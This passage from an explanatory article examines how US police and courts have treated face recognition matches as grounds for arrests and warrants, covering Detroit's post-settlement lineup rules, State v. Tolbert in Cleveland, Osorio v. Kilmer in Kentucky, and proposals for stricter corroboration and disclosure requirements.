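The detective argued in court that the victim's identification had supported probable cause. American courts accept reliable eyewitness identifications as probable cause, and the victim, unlike the person who picked Williams, had seen the offender in person. A witness with a good memory may reject a lookalike, so her choice can be informative. The three Detroit cases can't show how often witnesses reject lookalikes, because a rejection usually prevents the arrest. But a detective can't tell whether a particular witness recognised the offender or picked the most similar face.

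In August 2025, the federal court hearing Woodruff's case wrote that face recognition searches "may be fundamentally unreliable", citing flaws in the technology and operator errors. That remark does not settle whether the victim's choice gave the detective probable cause.

Williams settled his own suit against Detroit in 2024, and the settlement changed the police department's written rules. Two of them deal directly with lineups:

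- Officers may not arrest anyone, or request an arrest warrant, solely on a face recognition lead combined with a lineup identification. They need "additional independent reliable evidence".
- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence gives an independent basis for thinking the suspect committed the crime. A face recognition lead alone does not count.

The second rule applies earlier and protects the witness's memory as well as the suspect. Once a witness has picked a face, she may remember that face instead of the offender's, and a better lineup later can't undo this. As of December 2024, the ACLU knew of no other American police department with equivalent protections.

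### What judges have decided

A Minnesota case gives an example of independent corroboration. After a man stole a television from a clinic in Saint Paul in 2020, an analyst ran his picture through a face search and got 20 booking photos. She ruled out several people, decided that Gerald Archambault might be the man, and did not keep the search results. In September 2024 a judge excluded the face recognition evidence because neither the software nor the analyst's process reliably produced accurate results. He still refused to dismiss the case, because an independent tip naming Archambault was enough for probable cause. The order is attached to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

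A tip like this can be valuable if the caller knows the man, but it is independent of the search only if the caller names him without first hearing the name from police.

*State v. Tolbert*, the case in which the ACLU filed that brief, concerns what police must tell a judge about a match. In February 2024, street cameras in Cleveland, Ohio, recorded a man in dark Adidas clothes shooting another man, who later died. The gunman then ran towards 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man go from that area to a shop. His build, hairstyle, clothing and walk were similar to the gunman's. The detectives sent stills from the shop's video to a regional police intelligence centre, which used the program Clearview AI to compare his face with photographs from the internet.

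The centre called Qeyeon Tolbert a "likely match". Detectives found that his parole address was Apartment 1 of the building they had been watching, and they got a warrant to search it. They found a gun and a black Adidas jumpsuit, and a grand jury indicted Tolbert for murder.

In his sworn application, the detective said that police had "received an identification" from the centre. He didn't mention face recognition, the other candidates or the report's disclaimer that results were only leads and were not for use in court filings. In January 2025 the trial judge suppressed the evidence, so prosecutors could not use it at trial.

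The state appealed, and on September 25, 2025, a three-judge panel reversed that decision in *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025). The trial judge had not made the findings the law requires on whether the detective knowingly or recklessly made false statements, whether the rest of the application established probable cause without them, and whether the detective presented a significant inference of his own as a fact. The panel did not decide whether a face match can justify a search.

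The case went back to the trial court, which suppressed the evidence again, and the state appealed a second time. In April 2026 the ACLU and three other organisations asked the appeals court to uphold the suppression. That court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Tolbert's address is much better corroboration than the lineups in Detroit. Suppose one wrong candidate in 10,000 would happen to live in the building police were watching. The report showed at least eight candidate photos, and the chance that any of eight wrong candidates lived there would be at most one in 1,250. But the address supports only the claim that Tolbert was the man in the shop. Identifying that man as the gunman depends on his clothes, build and walk. Tolbert's lawyers also dispute that the parole record listed the apartment.

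Good corroboration doesn't excuse a misleading warrant application, because the judge who signs the warrant has to weigh that corroboration. The ACLU argues that without the "identification", the application linked the suspect only to a building with several apartments. The state replies that the door he used leads only to Apartment 1, but the detective left that out of the application.

Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in 2024 for trying to cash a fraudulent cheque, allegedly on the basis of a match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank, and he sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, over the arrest. On November 6, 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, *Osorio v. Kilmer*, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech.

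A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so no court has yet found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Meredith also refused, for now, to give him qualified immunity, which protects officials from suits unless they violated clearly established law. The judge saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

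The newsletter article *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026) adds that the software returned an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a different man's Facebook profile. If that is right, at least one of the results had to be wrong, and Kilmer could have seen this before investigating further.

### Rules that name the evidence

Most rules treat a match only as a lead. Under a typical policy text, published by the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. A detective can comply with that wording by adding a lineup or a second look at the photographs. Detroit already had a face recognition directive when its police arrested Woodruff, and the city accepts that a match can't provide probable cause.

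Officers also break rules they know. In a lawsuit over an arrest in Reno, Nevada, the officer testified in January 2026 that a match required corroboration and that he had none, according to the amended complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

Detroit's newer rules are stronger because they specify that a match and a lineup together are not enough for an arrest. A supervisor can see from the file whether a case has only those two things, without judging how convincing they are. But the two rules don't define "independent" or "reliable", so a supervisor might accept the lack of an alibi as corroboration.

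A more specific rule could list acceptable evidence, such as a record placing the suspect at the scene or recognition by an acquaintance who had not heard the suspect's name from police. No list will cover every case, and some offenders leave no evidence except their face on a video. A department could allow other evidence if the detective explains in writing why it would be unlikely to exist for an innocent lookalike. Some guilty people would still go free for longer, which is a real drawback in violent cases, but detectives could continue to investigate them.

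The best corroboration, such as a person's phone location history, can be hard to get because police usually need a warrant for it, and a match alone doesn't give them probable cause. So a detective should begin with checks that need no warrant: asking the suspect where he was, calling his employer, finding a recent photograph, and getting records from the victim or shop. The Cleveland detectives gathered much of their evidence by watching public streets.

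Judges can enforce a corroboration rule only if they know that police used face recognition. According to the ACLU, *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in 15 states had used it in more than 1,000 investigations and had routinely failed to tell defendants. A warrant application should state that the suspect's name came from a face recognition search, how many candidates the search returned, who compared the pictures, and what each later check found, including any result that favoured the suspect. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.
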